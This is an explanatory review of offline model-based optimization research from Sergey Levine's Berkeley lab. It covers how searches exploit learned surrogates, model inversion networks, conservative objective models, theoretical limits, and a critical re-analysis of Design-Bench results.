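# Offline model-based optimization at Sergey Levine's RAIL lab: designing from fixed data without exploiting the learned model

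## Why searching against a learned model goes wrong

Offline model-based optimization means finding a better design using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured scores. The design might be a protein sequence scored by brightness, a robot's leg proportions scored by walking speed, or a computer chip configuration scored by processing time. An engineer can train a model on this data to predict scores, then search for the design that the model rates highest. This is attractive when measuring a new design requires a laboratory experiment or a slow simulation. But it fails easily, because the search tends to end at designs that the model rates highly by mistake.

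The Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) is Sergey Levine's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, which works mainly on robotics and machine learning for decision-making. Aviral Kumar, Brandon Trabucco and Xinyang Geng did much of its work on offline model-based optimization with Levine, starting in 2019.

### The setting

*Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* (Kumar and Levine, 2019) starts from a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is a design, written as a list of numbers or symbols, and y = f(x) is its score. The true objective f is unknown. The goal is to find x* = argmax f(x), the design that maximizes f, using only the measurements in the dataset.

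A trivial baseline for any method is to return the best design already in the dataset. In *Designs from data*, Kumar and Geng (2021) treat beating this baseline as a basic requirement, since otherwise there is no reason to train anything.

In online optimization, the more familiar problem, the search measures new designs as it goes and adds the results to its data. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) describes online methods as optimistic because they try unfamiliar designs whether or not those designs turn out to be good. They can do this because a wrong prediction uses up only one measurement, and the result helps correct the model. Offline, a wrong prediction goes uncorrected until somebody builds the final design. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, accordingly finds that online methods seek out designs with uncertain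 scores to learn from them, while offline methods mostly avoid such designs.

### How the search exploits the surrogate

The simplest offline method is plain gradient ascent. First, train a surrogate f̂, a model that predicts scores, by minimizing its average squared error on the dataset. Then take a starting design and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the prediction:

x ← x + η∇f̂(x)

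Here ∇f̂(x) is the slope of the surrogate at the current design and η is the step size. After a set number of steps, the search returns the current design.

A made-up example with a single design variable shows what goes wrong. The true score is f(x) = 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2 with a score of 4. The dataset holds three designs, x = 0, 0.5 and 1, with scores 0, 1.75 and 3. The surrogate is a straight line fitted by least squares, f̂(x) = 0.083 + 3x, which is within 0.17 of all three scores. Gradient ascent starts from the best design in the dataset, x = 1, with step size 0.1. The slope is 3 everywhere, so each step adds 0.3 to x.

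| Steps | x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.08 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 5.78 | 3.99 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 9.38 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 12.08 | 0 |

The first three steps bring the design very close to the true peak. By the seventh step the design is worse than the one the search started from, and by the tenth it is worthless. The predicted score still rises by 0.9 at every step, so an engineer who sees only predictions can't tell that the search should have stopped at step 3. A single online measurement at x = 4 would give 0, and a line refitted to all four points would slope slightly downward (about −0.27), which would send the search back the other way.

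A parabola through the same three points would have been exactly right, with its peak at x = 2. But if the measurements were uncertain by a couple of tenths, there would be no reason in the data to prefer the parabola to the line. The result depends on what the surrogate predicts where there are no data, and nobody can check that by eye when the surrogate is a neural network and there are dozens of design variables.

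Searching also makes the surrogate's errors more harmful than they would be in ordinary prediction. A surrogate will overrate some unfamiliar designs and underrate others, and a search for the highest prediction favours the overrated ones. Kumar and Levine warn that the search may lead to the inputs where the surrogate is most wrong. Trabucco and colleagues compare the resulting designs to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. Kim and colleagues call the failure "objective hacking", after reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

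Machine learning models are usually tested on held-out data, but Kumar and Geng point out that this test is not a reliable safeguard here, because held-out designs resemble the training designs and the search moves away from them. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that low average error is also the wrong target, and that the surrogate should instead rank near-optimal designs above the rest. That seems like the right goal, but training on rankings would not by itself fix the example above, because the line already puts the three known designs in the correct order and still ranks x = 4 over x = 2. In their analysis, the dominant source of error is the mismatch between the dataset and the near-optimal designs.

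The search can also fail by leaving the set of valid designs, a problem that Kumar and Levine say earlier work rarely discussed. In many problems, valid designs are a tiny part of the space. Nearly every random grid of pixels is noise rather than a photograph, and similarly few random strings of amino acids are working proteins. Because a surrogate returns a number for any input, the search can move outside the valid designs and keep finding higher predicted scores. In the one-variable example, x = 4 was a bad design but still a valid one, with a true score of 0. Here the search may return something nobody could build or measure. The engineer can't simply rule out invalid designs, because the shape of the valid region is unknown.

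Keeping the search close to the dataset would reduce both problems but give up most of the possible gain. Trabucco and colleagues note that the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data distribution or past it, so a method has to move somewhat beyond the data to improve on it. The lab's two main remedies for this conflict are model inversion networks, which generate designs from a requested score, and conservative objective models, which train the surrogate to give low scores to the designs that the search is likely to reach.

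### Why a method can still beat its data

It isn't obvious that any offline method should do better than the best design on record. The lab's explanation is that many scores are sums over separate parts of the design:

f(x) = f₁(x[1]) + f₂(x[2]) + … + f_N(x[N])

where x[1], x[2] and so on are groups of variables that do not overlap. If one past design has an excellent first part and another has an excellent second part, a method that learns the parts separately can put the two together, even though no past design had both.

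Trabucco and colleagues show this on the toy function f(x, y) = −x² − y², whose best point is (0, 0). A dataset might contain (0, 3) and (3, 0), each scoring −9, and nothing near the origin. Combining the good x of the first with the good y of the second gives a score of 0. In their demonstration, even gradient ascent with no protection reached a point that scored well above the best one in the dataset. Kumar and Geng add, however, that no improvement would have been possible if all the points lay along a thin line parallel to the x-axis, because such data carry almost no information about the effect of y.

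*Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, including Levine and Pieter Abbeel, 2024) turns the idea into a theorem. It begins with the case of no structure, where the surrogate is just a table with one entry per possible design. If we fill the unseen entries with random values, the search picks whichever happens to be highest. If we fill them with minus infinity, the most cautious choice possible, the search returns the best design in the dataset. So caution alone keeps the search safe, but improving on the dataset requires an assumption that relates unseen designs to seen ones.

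Kuba and colleagues express their assumption as a graph with one node for each design variable. An edge joins two variables unless their effects on the score add once all the other variables are fixed. For a smooth f, an edge is missing exactly when the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero everywhere. A clique is a group of variables in which every pair has an edge, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. They prove that, under a mild condition, f is a sum of functions, one for each maximal clique. The cliques may overlap, so this is more general than the sum over separate parts.

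The payoff is a bound on regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the true score of what the method proposes. In words, a small regret requires three things besides a reasonable amount of data:

- Good settings of each clique must appear in the dataset reasonably often. They need not appear together in any one design.
- The contributions of different cliques must not rise and fall in lockstep across the dataset. The bound contains a factor √(1/(1 − σ)), where σ caps the correlation between them, and at σ = 1 the guarantee is void. If two parts always change together, nobody can work out which of them earned the score.
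- The surrogate must be of a kind that can represent the true part-functions.

The saving comes from the first requirement. For ten variables with four possible values each and a dataset drawn uniformly at random, the coverage factor in the regret bound without structure is 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the largest clique is a pair, the factor is 4² = 16. Pessimism about unfamiliar designs helps in a narrower way. The theorem requires coverage of every setting that the search might choose, while a pessimistic method needs coverage only of the optimal ones. In this example, though, the factor without structure would still be about a million.

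The evidence that this works in practice is weaker than the theoretical case. Kuba and colleagues tested it on artificial functions built from overlapping groups of three variables, with up to 41 variables in total. A surrogate split along the graph led to better designs than plain gradient ascent, which soon produced invalid designs, or conservative objective models, and its advantage grew with the number of variables. But these functions were built to have the structure the method assumes. For a real protein or chip, researchers have to infer the graph from the data. The paper's procedure for inferring it assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, or that a learned re-encoding makes them roughly so, and it can miss an interaction whose effects average out to zero.

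### Functions that nobody can optimize from samples

*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) shows that there are functions no offline method can optimize, even though people can learn them from data and can optimize them once they know them.

Their main case is maximum coverage. Suppose an advertiser can rent k of n billboards and wants as many people as possible to see at least one. The score of a set of billboards is the number of distinct people it reaches. Such functions can be learned from a moderate number of samples (polynomial in n), in the sense that the surrogate is nearly right on most sets drawn the same way. They are also easy to optimize when known. Repeatedly adding the billboard that reaches the most new people gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. But no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction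 of the best score from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution they are drawn from. For coverage functions of polynomial size, the guaranteed fraction can be no better than 2^(−Ω(√log n)), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. More computing time would not help, because the samples lack the necessary information.

The proof places one good group of billboards among many bad ones. In a small sample, the good and bad groups yield identical scores. In a large sample, extra "masking" billboards already reach everybody, so the groups no longer affect the score. An algorithm can therefore learn exactly which billboards belong to each group and still have to guess which group is good. Its surrogate can be accurate on practically every set it is tested on and still be useless for choosing the best one.

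*The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves a similar result for convex functions, which are usually easy to optimize. Even when such a function is learnable, getting meaningfully close to its optimum can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee for the whole class of functions, but they don't show whether proteins or chips resemble the bad cases. Balkanski and colleagues also have positive results, which fit the sum-of-parts argument. Optimization from samples is almost perfect if the score is purely additive and each element enters the samples independently, and the guarantee weakens as the function departs from additivity. Richer data can also help. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) recovers a constant-fraction guarantee for maximum coverage if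 each sample records which people a set reached as well as how many, under some conditions on how the samples are generated.

Optimization needs more than a surrogate that is accurate on average, but it doesn't need one that is accurate everywhere. Balkanski and colleagues had already shown the latter with a class of functions that cannot be learned everywhere but is easy to optimize from samples. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate condition, which requires the surrogate to be accurate only at the points the optimizer visits while running on it. They prove that this is enough for greedy selection and local search on two broad families of problems that include maximum coverage. For gradient descent on convex functions, the surrogate's gradients have to be accurate along the path, but its values don't. If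 the gradient error never exceeds ζ and the search region has diameter D, the final error is at most ζD plus a term that vanishes as the number of steps grows.

The straight-line surrogate fails this test. Its slope is 3, while the true slope is 2 at the starting point and −4 at x = 4, so the slope error grows from 1 to 7 along the path. An engineer with only a dataset cannot calculate this error, because doing so requires knowing f. Qian and colleagues' practical method instead builds plausible improvement paths from the dataset and learns from those. They call its link to the theorems "motivational rather than a formal implication".

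## Model inversion networks and conservative objective models

Kim and colleagues classify model inversion networks as generative modelling and conservative objective models as surrogate modelling. Conservative objective models keep the gradient search and change only how the surrogate is trained.

### Model inversion networks

Kumar and Levine attribute part of the trouble with plain gradient ascent to the size of the surrogate's input. A design may have thousands of variables, which gives the search many ways to find one that the surrogate scores incorrectly. Their method reverses the mapping by training a network that takes in a score and returns a design. A single number is easy to keep within a sensible range, and a network trained to produce designs like those in the dataset should mostly produce valid ones.

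Many designs can have the same score, so the network also takes in a random vector z, and changing z gives a different design for the same score. Kumar and Levine call the network an inverse map and write it f_θ⁻¹(y, z), where θ stands for its adjustable weights. They train it as a conditional generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks with opposed goals. The generator (here the inverse map) produces designs for given scores. The discriminator, Disc(x|y), estimates the probability that a design x with stated score y came from the dataset and not from the generator. Both networks train on the same quantity, where E denotes an average:

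E_y [ E_{x from data} log Disc(x|y) + E_z log(1 − Disc(f_θ⁻¹(y, z)|y)) ]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity by distinguishing real designs from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to lower it by producing designs that the discriminator classifies as real ones with that score.

It matters how often each score comes up in training. The engineer will only ever request high scores, so accuracy at low scores is mostly wasted effort. But training on nothing except the best few designs would leave the network with too little data. Kumar and Levine express this trade-off as a bound on the expected squared error of the training gradient, measured against an ideal distribution p* that is concentrated on the best score:

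C₁·E[1/N_y] + C₂·d₂(p‖p_D)/|D| + C₃·D_TV(p*, p)²

Here p is the distribution of scores used in training, p_D is the distribution in the dataset, N_y is the number of designs with score y, and |D| is the size of the dataset. The first two terms are variance, and they grow when training relies on rare scores or when p is far from p_D, as measured by d₂. The third term is bias, which grows with the distance D_TV between p and the ideal p*.

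In practice, they sort the scores into bins. A bin with N designs and score b gets a share of training proportional to

N/(N + K) · exp(−|b − y*|/s)

where y* is the best score in the dataset and K and s are constants. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text says that high scores get more weight.) The exponential favours high scores, and the first factor holds back bins with few designs. With K = 10, for example, that factor is 0.17 for a bin of two designs and 0.99 for a bin of 1,000.

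After training, the engineer must choose which score to request. Requesting the best score in the dataset offers no improvement, but the network has not learned to produce designs for scores far above it. Kumar and Levine therefore train a separate surrogate f̂ and search over y and z for the highest prediction f̂(f_θ⁻¹(y, z)), requiring that the prediction be close to the requested y and that z be reasonably probable under the distribution it was drawn from in training. If the request is 10 and the surrogate predicts 6 for the resulting design, the request was probably too far beyond the data. This check is only a heuristic, since both networks learn from the same data and could make matching errors that let a poor design pass.

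Kumar and Levine tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, scoring each image by the thickness of its pen stroke. When they told the network which digit to draw, its images had a mean score of 237.6, compared with 149.0 for the dataset. When they gave it the top half of an image to complete, the mean was 223.6, and with only the top quarter it was 234.3. The comparison is with the average digit rather than the thickest, so we can't tell from these figures whether the method beat the best design in its dataset.

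When the task accepted any digit, plain gradient ascent on a surrogate turned on pixels all over the image, and the results were no longer digits. The inversion network produced thick strokes that still looked like digits. Without the agreement check, it sometimes produced invalid images, and without the extra weight on high scores, it sometimes failed to reach the highest scores.

A test on photographs of faces better shows whether the method can go beyond its data. The score was the negative of the person's age, so the goal was to generate the youngest possible face. Kumar and Levine estimated the ages of the generated faces by having thirteen people compare pairs of faces. A network trained only on faces older than 15 produced faces with an average estimated age of 13.6. With a cutoff of 25, the average was 26.2 and the youngest face was 23.9, so most of the improvement disappeared.

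A labelling task shows most clearly what each ingredient contributes. Each photograph in the dataset, drawn from CIFAR-10, had one attempted label and a record of whether that label was correct; 49% were. Kumar and Levine's full method correctly labelled 92.2% of new photographs, compared with 91.4% without the agreement check and 89.0% without the extra weight on high scores.

### Conservative objective models

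Kumar and Geng later gave two reasons to avoid generating designs this way. Generative models are hard to train, and here they have to be accurate at the edge of the data distribution, where examples are scarce, because that is where the better designs are. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use no generator at all. They train one surrogate to give low scores to the designs that gradient ascent is likely to reach. Its loss is

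½ · mean (f̂(x) − y)² + α · [mean f̂(x⁻) − mean f̂(x)]

The first part is the ordinary squared error on the dataset. In the second part, x⁻ is an adversarial design and α sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing adversarial designs alone could also lower the predictions on known designs, so the last term pushes those back up.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take some designs from the dataset.
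2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each one on the current surrogate. The endpoints are the adversarial designs.
3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss.

As the surrogate changes, ascent ends at different designs, and the penalty applies to each new endpoint. This includes any that are good designs, because nobody knows their true scores. The penalty therefore limits how much improvement the surrogate can predict away from the data, rather than correcting particular errors.

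The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method by Kumar, Levine and others for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from logged experience alone. Such a system can overestimate the value of actions missing from the log, so conservative Q-learning uses a similar penalty to push those values down.

The final search is plain gradient ascent on the trained surrogate. It also takes 50 steps, because training only lowered predictions in the region that 50 steps can reach from the data. A longer search could leave that region and find overrated designs again. Because the search is limited to 50 steps, it makes sense to start from the best known design, which already has a high measured score.

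### The worked example with the penalty

In the earlier example, a straight line fitted to three designs led gradient ascent from x = 1 to x = 4, where the true score is 0. The same example shows what the penalty does. Ten steps of size 0.1 on a line with slope b move any design by exactly b. If each update treats the adversarial designs as fixed, the penalty pulls the slope down with force αb, while the data pull it back towards 3 with force (3 − b)/6. The two balance at

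b = 3/(1 + 6α)

| α | Fitted slope | Final x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 12.08 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 2.875 | 6.04 | 3.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.52 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 3.18 |

Even a weak penalty prevents the disaster, though the predicted score is still nearly twice the true one. At α = 0.5 the search ends close to the peak, but the prediction is too low. At α = 5 the line is almost flat, and the search hardly improves on the best known design, which scores 3. The ideal α is 1/3, which puts the search exactly on the peak at x = 2, but an engineer with only the three measurements could not know that.

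Trabucco and colleagues avoid setting α by hand. They minimize the squared error subject to a limit τ on the gap between the two mean predictions:

mean f̂(x⁻) − mean f̂(x) ≤ τ

During training, α rises while the gap is above τ and falls while it is below. Which α works depends on the scale of the scores, so they first rescale every dataset to the same mean and spread. This lets them use the same τ across many tasks, 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones. In the worked example, the gap is b², so τ = 0.5 without rescaling would give a slope of 0.71 and a final design at x = 1.71, with a true score of 3.91.

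But the user must still choose τ. In their tests, higher values of τ made the search more stable, which is surprising because a higher τ permits more optimism. Qi, Su and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) that choosing one setting for a whole set of benchmark tasks still requires true scores. Kumar and Geng count tuning without new measurements among the most important open problems in the field.

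### What the theory guarantees

Proposition 1 in the conservative-model paper gives conditions under which the surrogate does not overestimate on average:

E[f̂(x_T)] ≤ E[f(x_T)]

Here x_T is the design that gradient ascent reaches after T steps, and the average is over starting points throughout the dataset. The proof assumes that the true objective and the surrogate can each change only at a limited rate, and that the surrogate's limit is sufficiently larger. It also assumes that the network behaves like an extremely wide one, for which a small training update changes the predictions almost linearly (the neural tangent kernel approximation), and that random noise gives every possible design some chance of appearing among the adversarial designs. The proof also requires α to be large enough.

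Under the wide-network approximation, a quantity G(x, x′) describes how much a training update at design x′ changes the prediction at design x. Each training step lowers the prediction at x in proportion to

α · [mean G(x, adversarial designs) − mean G(x, known designs)]

So predictions fall where a design is more closely tied to the adversarial designs than to the data. The proof shows that this reduction is never negative on average over the designs that gradient ascent reaches, and that with a large enough α, the accumulated reduction is enough for the bound to hold.

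The proposition covers only an average, although the paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that these models "never overestimate" designs close to the data. In the worked example, the average bound holds once α reaches 1/6. At α = 0.2, the three endpoints have a mean prediction of 3.44, below their mean true score of 3.81. But the search from the best known design ends at a point with a prediction of 4.12 and a true score of 3.87, so the surrogate overestimates the design that the engineer would build. Trabucco and colleagues extend the bound to the final design, but only with an added allowance that depends on how far that design is from the other endpoints.

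A lower bound also doesn't imply a good design. The surrogate with α = 5 easily satisfies the bound but is nearly useless for finding improvements. The guarantee is about avoiding overestimation near the data, and the theory gives no rule for choosing an α that also allows the search to find better designs.

A stability test provides more practical evidence. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score, which was not available to the search, at every step. Plain gradient ascent reached good designs if stopped at the right step, but the true score soon fell as it continued. With the conservative surrogate, the true score stayed high over a wide range of step counts.

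### One network with two jobs

In *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, Beckham and Pal (2023) argue that the conservative penalty gives one network two incompatible tasks. An energy-based model gives each design x a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), where the network computes the energy E, so plausible designs have low energy. Contrastive divergence, a standard way to train such a model, lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples that the model reaches in a few steps from them. If we set f̂(x) = −E(x), this training method is almost exactly the conservative penalty. The squared error therefore trains f̂ to predict a design's score, while the penalty trains the same f̂ to measure the design's plausibility.

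Beckham and Pal tested this on a two-dimensional toy problem in which only points on a spiral are valid designs and scores increase towards the centre. The centre is not on the spiral, so the best valid designs are on the spiral's innermost part. With α = 0, the surrogate's gradient pointed towards the invalid centre. With α = 50, it pointed towards the spiral but was largely unaffected by the score. The original method's samples also lacked variety, because gradient ascent only climbs to peaks. Adding random noise to the search fixed that, but they still found no α that gave samples both on the spiral and near the centre. They got better results by training one network for plausibility and another for the score, then following a weighted sum of the two gradients. Most samples then landed on the inner part of the spiral.

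This is a weakness, but the test is harsher than the method's intended use. The noisy searches started at random points and ran for 50,000 steps, whereas the search with a conservative objective model starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, so the model needs to be reliable only near the data. The conflict still appears in the worked example. At α = 0.5 the line predicts 1.21 and 1.96 for the designs at x = 0 and x = 1, whose measured scores are 0 and 3. A neural network can more easily than a line fit the data and still predict lower scores away from them, but Qi and colleagues also found that conservative surrogates were more distorted than their own on designs like those in the dataset.

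### Two other remedies

Levine's group also tried methods that predict average scores for unfamiliar designs without explicitly pushing those scores down. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Fu and Levine (2021) divide the range of scores into 20 or 40 bins and keep one model for each bin. To assess a design, they add it to the dataset with a different made-up score for each model, train the models, and compute the probability each assigns to its own made-up score. They then divide these probabilities by their sum to get a distribution over scores. For a design near the data, only scores that fit the neighbouring measurements remain probable. A flexible model can fit almost any score to a design far from the data, so the distribution there is wide and its mean is unremarkable. Retraining every model at each step of the search would be too slow,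 so they update each one only slightly as the design moves. Trabucco and colleagues consider the need for several models and for binned scores to be drawbacks.

Qi and colleagues use a single surrogate with two parts, one that turns a design into an internal representation and one that predicts a score from it. They train the first part so that a discriminator cannot distinguish the representations of optimized designs from those of designs in the dataset. If the search goes too far, the representation loses the information that separates good designs from bad ones, and the prediction moves towards the dataset's mean score. They can also use the discriminator to tune the method offline, by keeping only the settings at which it does little better than chance and then choosing the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. On continuous design tasks, this rule did about as well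 as tuning with true scores, while the offline rules they tried for conservative objective models did much worse.

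## Design-Bench: what the scores show and what they measure

Researchers used to test each new offline method on tasks they chose themselves, so published scores gave little idea which method worked best. Trabucco and colleagues released Design-Bench in 2022 to give every method the same datasets and rules. They meant it to present the difficulties of real design problems and did not expect it to produce usable robots or drugs.

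### The tasks and the rules

| Task | Goal | Designs | Variables | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence that binds strongly to a chosen protein | 32,898 | 8 | Lookup table |
| TF Bind 10 | The same, with a longer sequence | 50,000 | 10 | Lookup table |
| NAS | Neural network that classifies images accurately | 1,771 | 64 | Training and testing the network |
| ChEMBL | Molecule with a high reading in one laboratory test | 1,093 | 31 | Random forest |
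| Superconductor | Material that superconducts at a high temperature | 21,263 | 86 | Random forest |
| Ant Morphology | Four-legged robot body that runs fast | 25,009 | 60 | Simulator |
| D'Kitty Morphology | Four-legged robot body that walks to a target | 25,009 | 56 | Simulator |
| Hopper Controller | Neural network weights that make a robot hop | 3,200 | 5,126 | Simulator |

The oracle supplies the score that counts as true. For two tasks, the oracle is a random forest, a learned model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

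Most tasks hide the best designs from the methods, so that there is something better to find. On TF Bind 8, methods see only the lower-scoring half of all possible sequences. The benchmark also hides the top half of the ChEMBL molecules, the top 30% of the NAS networks and the top 20% of the superconductors. For the two robot bodies, the paper says that it removes the top 40%, but Qian and colleagues count 10,004 designs in each released dataset, which is the bottom 40%. Hopper hides nothing. (The sizes in the table include the hidden designs for ChEMBL, Superconductor and the robot bodies.)

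Each method proposes 128 designs, the oracle scores them all, and the best one counts. The reported figure is the average over eight runs, on the scale

(y − y_min)/(y_max − y_min)

where y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest scores in the full dataset, including the hidden part. A score of 1 therefore equals the best design on record. The best visible design scores 0.439 on TF Bind 8 but 1.0 on Hopper.

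How hard it is to beat the visible data depends on the task. On D'Kitty, a small change to the angle of one leg can ruin a good design. On TF Bind 8, half of all possible sequences score at least as high as the best visible one, so 128 sequences picked at random would almost certainly include an improvement.

The hidden robot bodies also came from the same search runs as the visible ones, so good designs may lie fairly close to the data. In a real project, they may lie farther away. Lyu and colleagues tested surrogates on the Branin function, a standard two-variable test problem, after removing the best 40% of the points. The surrogates made more mistakes when ranking near-optimal designs against worse ones as the comparison extended farther from the data.

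### The original scores

The table gives best-of-128 scores for the lab's two methods and four simpler ones. "Ensemble ascent" is gradient ascent on the average prediction of five surrogates. CMA-ES is a classical search that samples designs from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the samples with the highest predicted scores. Bayesian optimization normally takes new measurements as it runs, but here it uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

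| Task | Best visible | Plain ascent | Ensemble ascent | CMA-ES | Bayesian opt. | Model inversion | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.798 | 0.905 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.730 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 1.079 | 0.717 | 0.459 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.652 | 0.085 | 0.596 | 0.000 | 0.633 |
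| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.465 | 0.402 | 0.469* | 0.439 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 1.214 | 0.819 | 0.913* | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.724 | 0.896 | 0.945* | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 0.604 | 0.550 | 0.424 | 2.056 |
| Average, all eight | 0.600 | 0.637 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.624 | 0.898 |
| Average without Hopper | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.650 | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.652 | 0.732 |

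The averages in the last two rows were calculated for this report from the published scores. Conservative models have a clear lead over all eight tasks, but it comes entirely from Hopper. Without Hopper, they average slightly below Bayesian optimization and about the same as CMA-ES. Hopper affects the averages so much because its scores run well above 1, while scores on the other tasks rarely exceed 1.

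The 2021 paper on conservative models has the same weakness. In it, Trabucco and colleagues reported an average score of 0.985 over seven tasks, 16% above the next best method. Without Hopper, the average is about 0.81, against 0.80 for model inversion networks. The final benchmark omits two of the other six tasks, one on a fluorescent protein and one on a stretch of RNA, because the methods' scores on them barely differed. On the protein task, eight of the ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865.

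Trabucco and colleagues judged that plain gradient ascent and CMA-ES were each competitive with more complex methods on four of the eight tasks, and suggested that generative models may be unnecessary for some problems.

The asterisks mark corrections to an apparent copying error. In the preprint server version of the paper, the model inversion row repeats the ensemble ascent scores and standard deviations for Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty. The printed Ant score of 0.445 can't be right, because the same paper gives 0.618 as the median score of the same designs, and the best of a set can't score below its median. The paper also lists unscaled scores, which convert to the corrected values above. With those values, the average for model inversion networks is 0.745, which matches the 2021 paper. With the repeated figures, it would be 0.675.

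Some of the conservative scores are doubtful too. On TF Bind 8, the unscaled scores and the 2021 paper both give 0.945, not 0.973. On TF Bind 10, the unscaled score converts to about 0.63, not 0.730. With both changes, the conservative average would be 0.882 over all eight tasks and 0.714 without Hopper. The ChEMBL scores are the least trustworthy, because the scaled and unscaled versions rank the methods differently.

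### The best design and the typical one

The best of 128 designs can be excellent even when most of them are poor. The 2021 paper also reports median scores, which better indicate what an engineer would get by building a single design.

| Task | Best visible | Conservative, best of 128 | Conservative, median | Plain ascent, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.000 | 2.056 | 0.375 | 0.092 |
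| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.476 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.944 | 0.519 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.885 | 0.509 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.945 | 0.497 | 0.609 |

Compared with the best design already in the dataset, the conservative model's typical design is far worse on Hopper, slightly worse on Superconductor and Ant, and about equal on D'Kitty. The penalty makes typical designs much better than those of plain ascent on the three robot tasks, and conservative models had the highest average median of all the methods tested (0.590, with model inversion networks next at 0.574). But the penalty can also make designs much worse, as on Superconductor, where the median design from plain ascent beats the best of 128 from the conservative model.

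The large gains therefore depend on testing many proposals. If each proposal independently had a 2% chance of being very good, a batch of 128 would contain at least one very good design 92% of the time, but an engineer who built only one would almost never get one. CMA-ES on Ant is an extreme case. Its best-of-128 score of 1.214 is the highest in that row, but its median is −0.045, below the worst design in the full dataset.

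In TF Bind 8, the visible data are the lower-scoring half of all sequences, so the top visible score, about 0.439, is also the median for all sequences. Model inversion networks had a median score of 0.421, so their typical proposal was no better than a sequence chosen at random.

Trabucco and colleagues defend the best-of-128 rule by arguing that real projects usually test a batch of proposals and then use the best one. In their tests of smaller batches, the conservative model came close to its full score on Hopper with 55 proposals, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own, lower maximum. The defence is reasonable where a laboratory can test dozens of designs in parallel, but weaker for aircraft design, which the same paper gives as a motivation for offline methods.

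### When a learned model is the judge

For Superconductor and ChEMBL, the optimization method searches for designs that one learned model predicts will score well, and another learned model then scores them. A high score might mean that the design is good, or that both models overestimate it.

Trabucco and colleagues checked these oracles with rank correlation, which is 1 when predictions put designs in exactly the right order and 0 when there is no relationship. The Superconductor forest reached about 0.92 on held-out materials. The ChEMBL forest reached only 0.71, even though the researchers had picked that laboratory test because a forest could predict it unusually well. Most other tests in the database gave less than 0.5.

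Design-Bench argues that a benchmark is of little use if every entry requires a laboratory experiment. The training scores are still real measurements, and the learned oracle scores only the final designs. The oracle learns from more data than the methods see, including the hidden top designs, so it should be more accurate in the region where the methods search. The paper accepts that using an oracle makes the benchmark less realistic, but considers the trade-off worthwhile.

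The extra data help, but the rank correlations were measured on held-out designs, and that test cannot show whether a surrogate is safe to optimize against. Nobody synthesized the proposed materials to check the forest's predictions. A random forest also predicts by averaging scores from its training data, so it can never score a material above the best one in that data.

The simulators could also give an unusual robot body a low score because the benchmark's controller can't move it well. Trabucco and colleagues trained that controller in advance on bodies close to the standard design. The two DNA tasks have the most reliable oracles, since researchers have measured every possible sequence.

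### Why nobody can tune honestly without the true score

Every method has settings, such as the number of search steps or the strength of a penalty. The best settings produce designs with the highest true scores, but measuring those scores requires the oracle. Design-Bench forbids using the oracle for tuning because an engineer with a fixed dataset would not have one.

Hiding part of the visible data doesn't solve this. If an engineer set aside the best tenth of the designs and ran each version of the method on the rest, few, if any, of the proposed designs would match those set aside, because there are dozens of continuous variables. The true scores of the others would still be unknown. The engineer can measure prediction error on the designs set aside, but low error doesn't ensure that the search will find good designs.

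Trabucco and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate by its error on held-out data and a generative model by how well it fits such data. They had no offline rule for choosing the number of gradient steps, so they fixed it at 200 and left a better criterion to future work. Implementation choices like these can greatly affect results. Their gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse on Hopper when they did not first rescale designs and scores to a standard range. They suggest that careful scaling explains why their plain gradient ascent did better than the versions in earlier papers.

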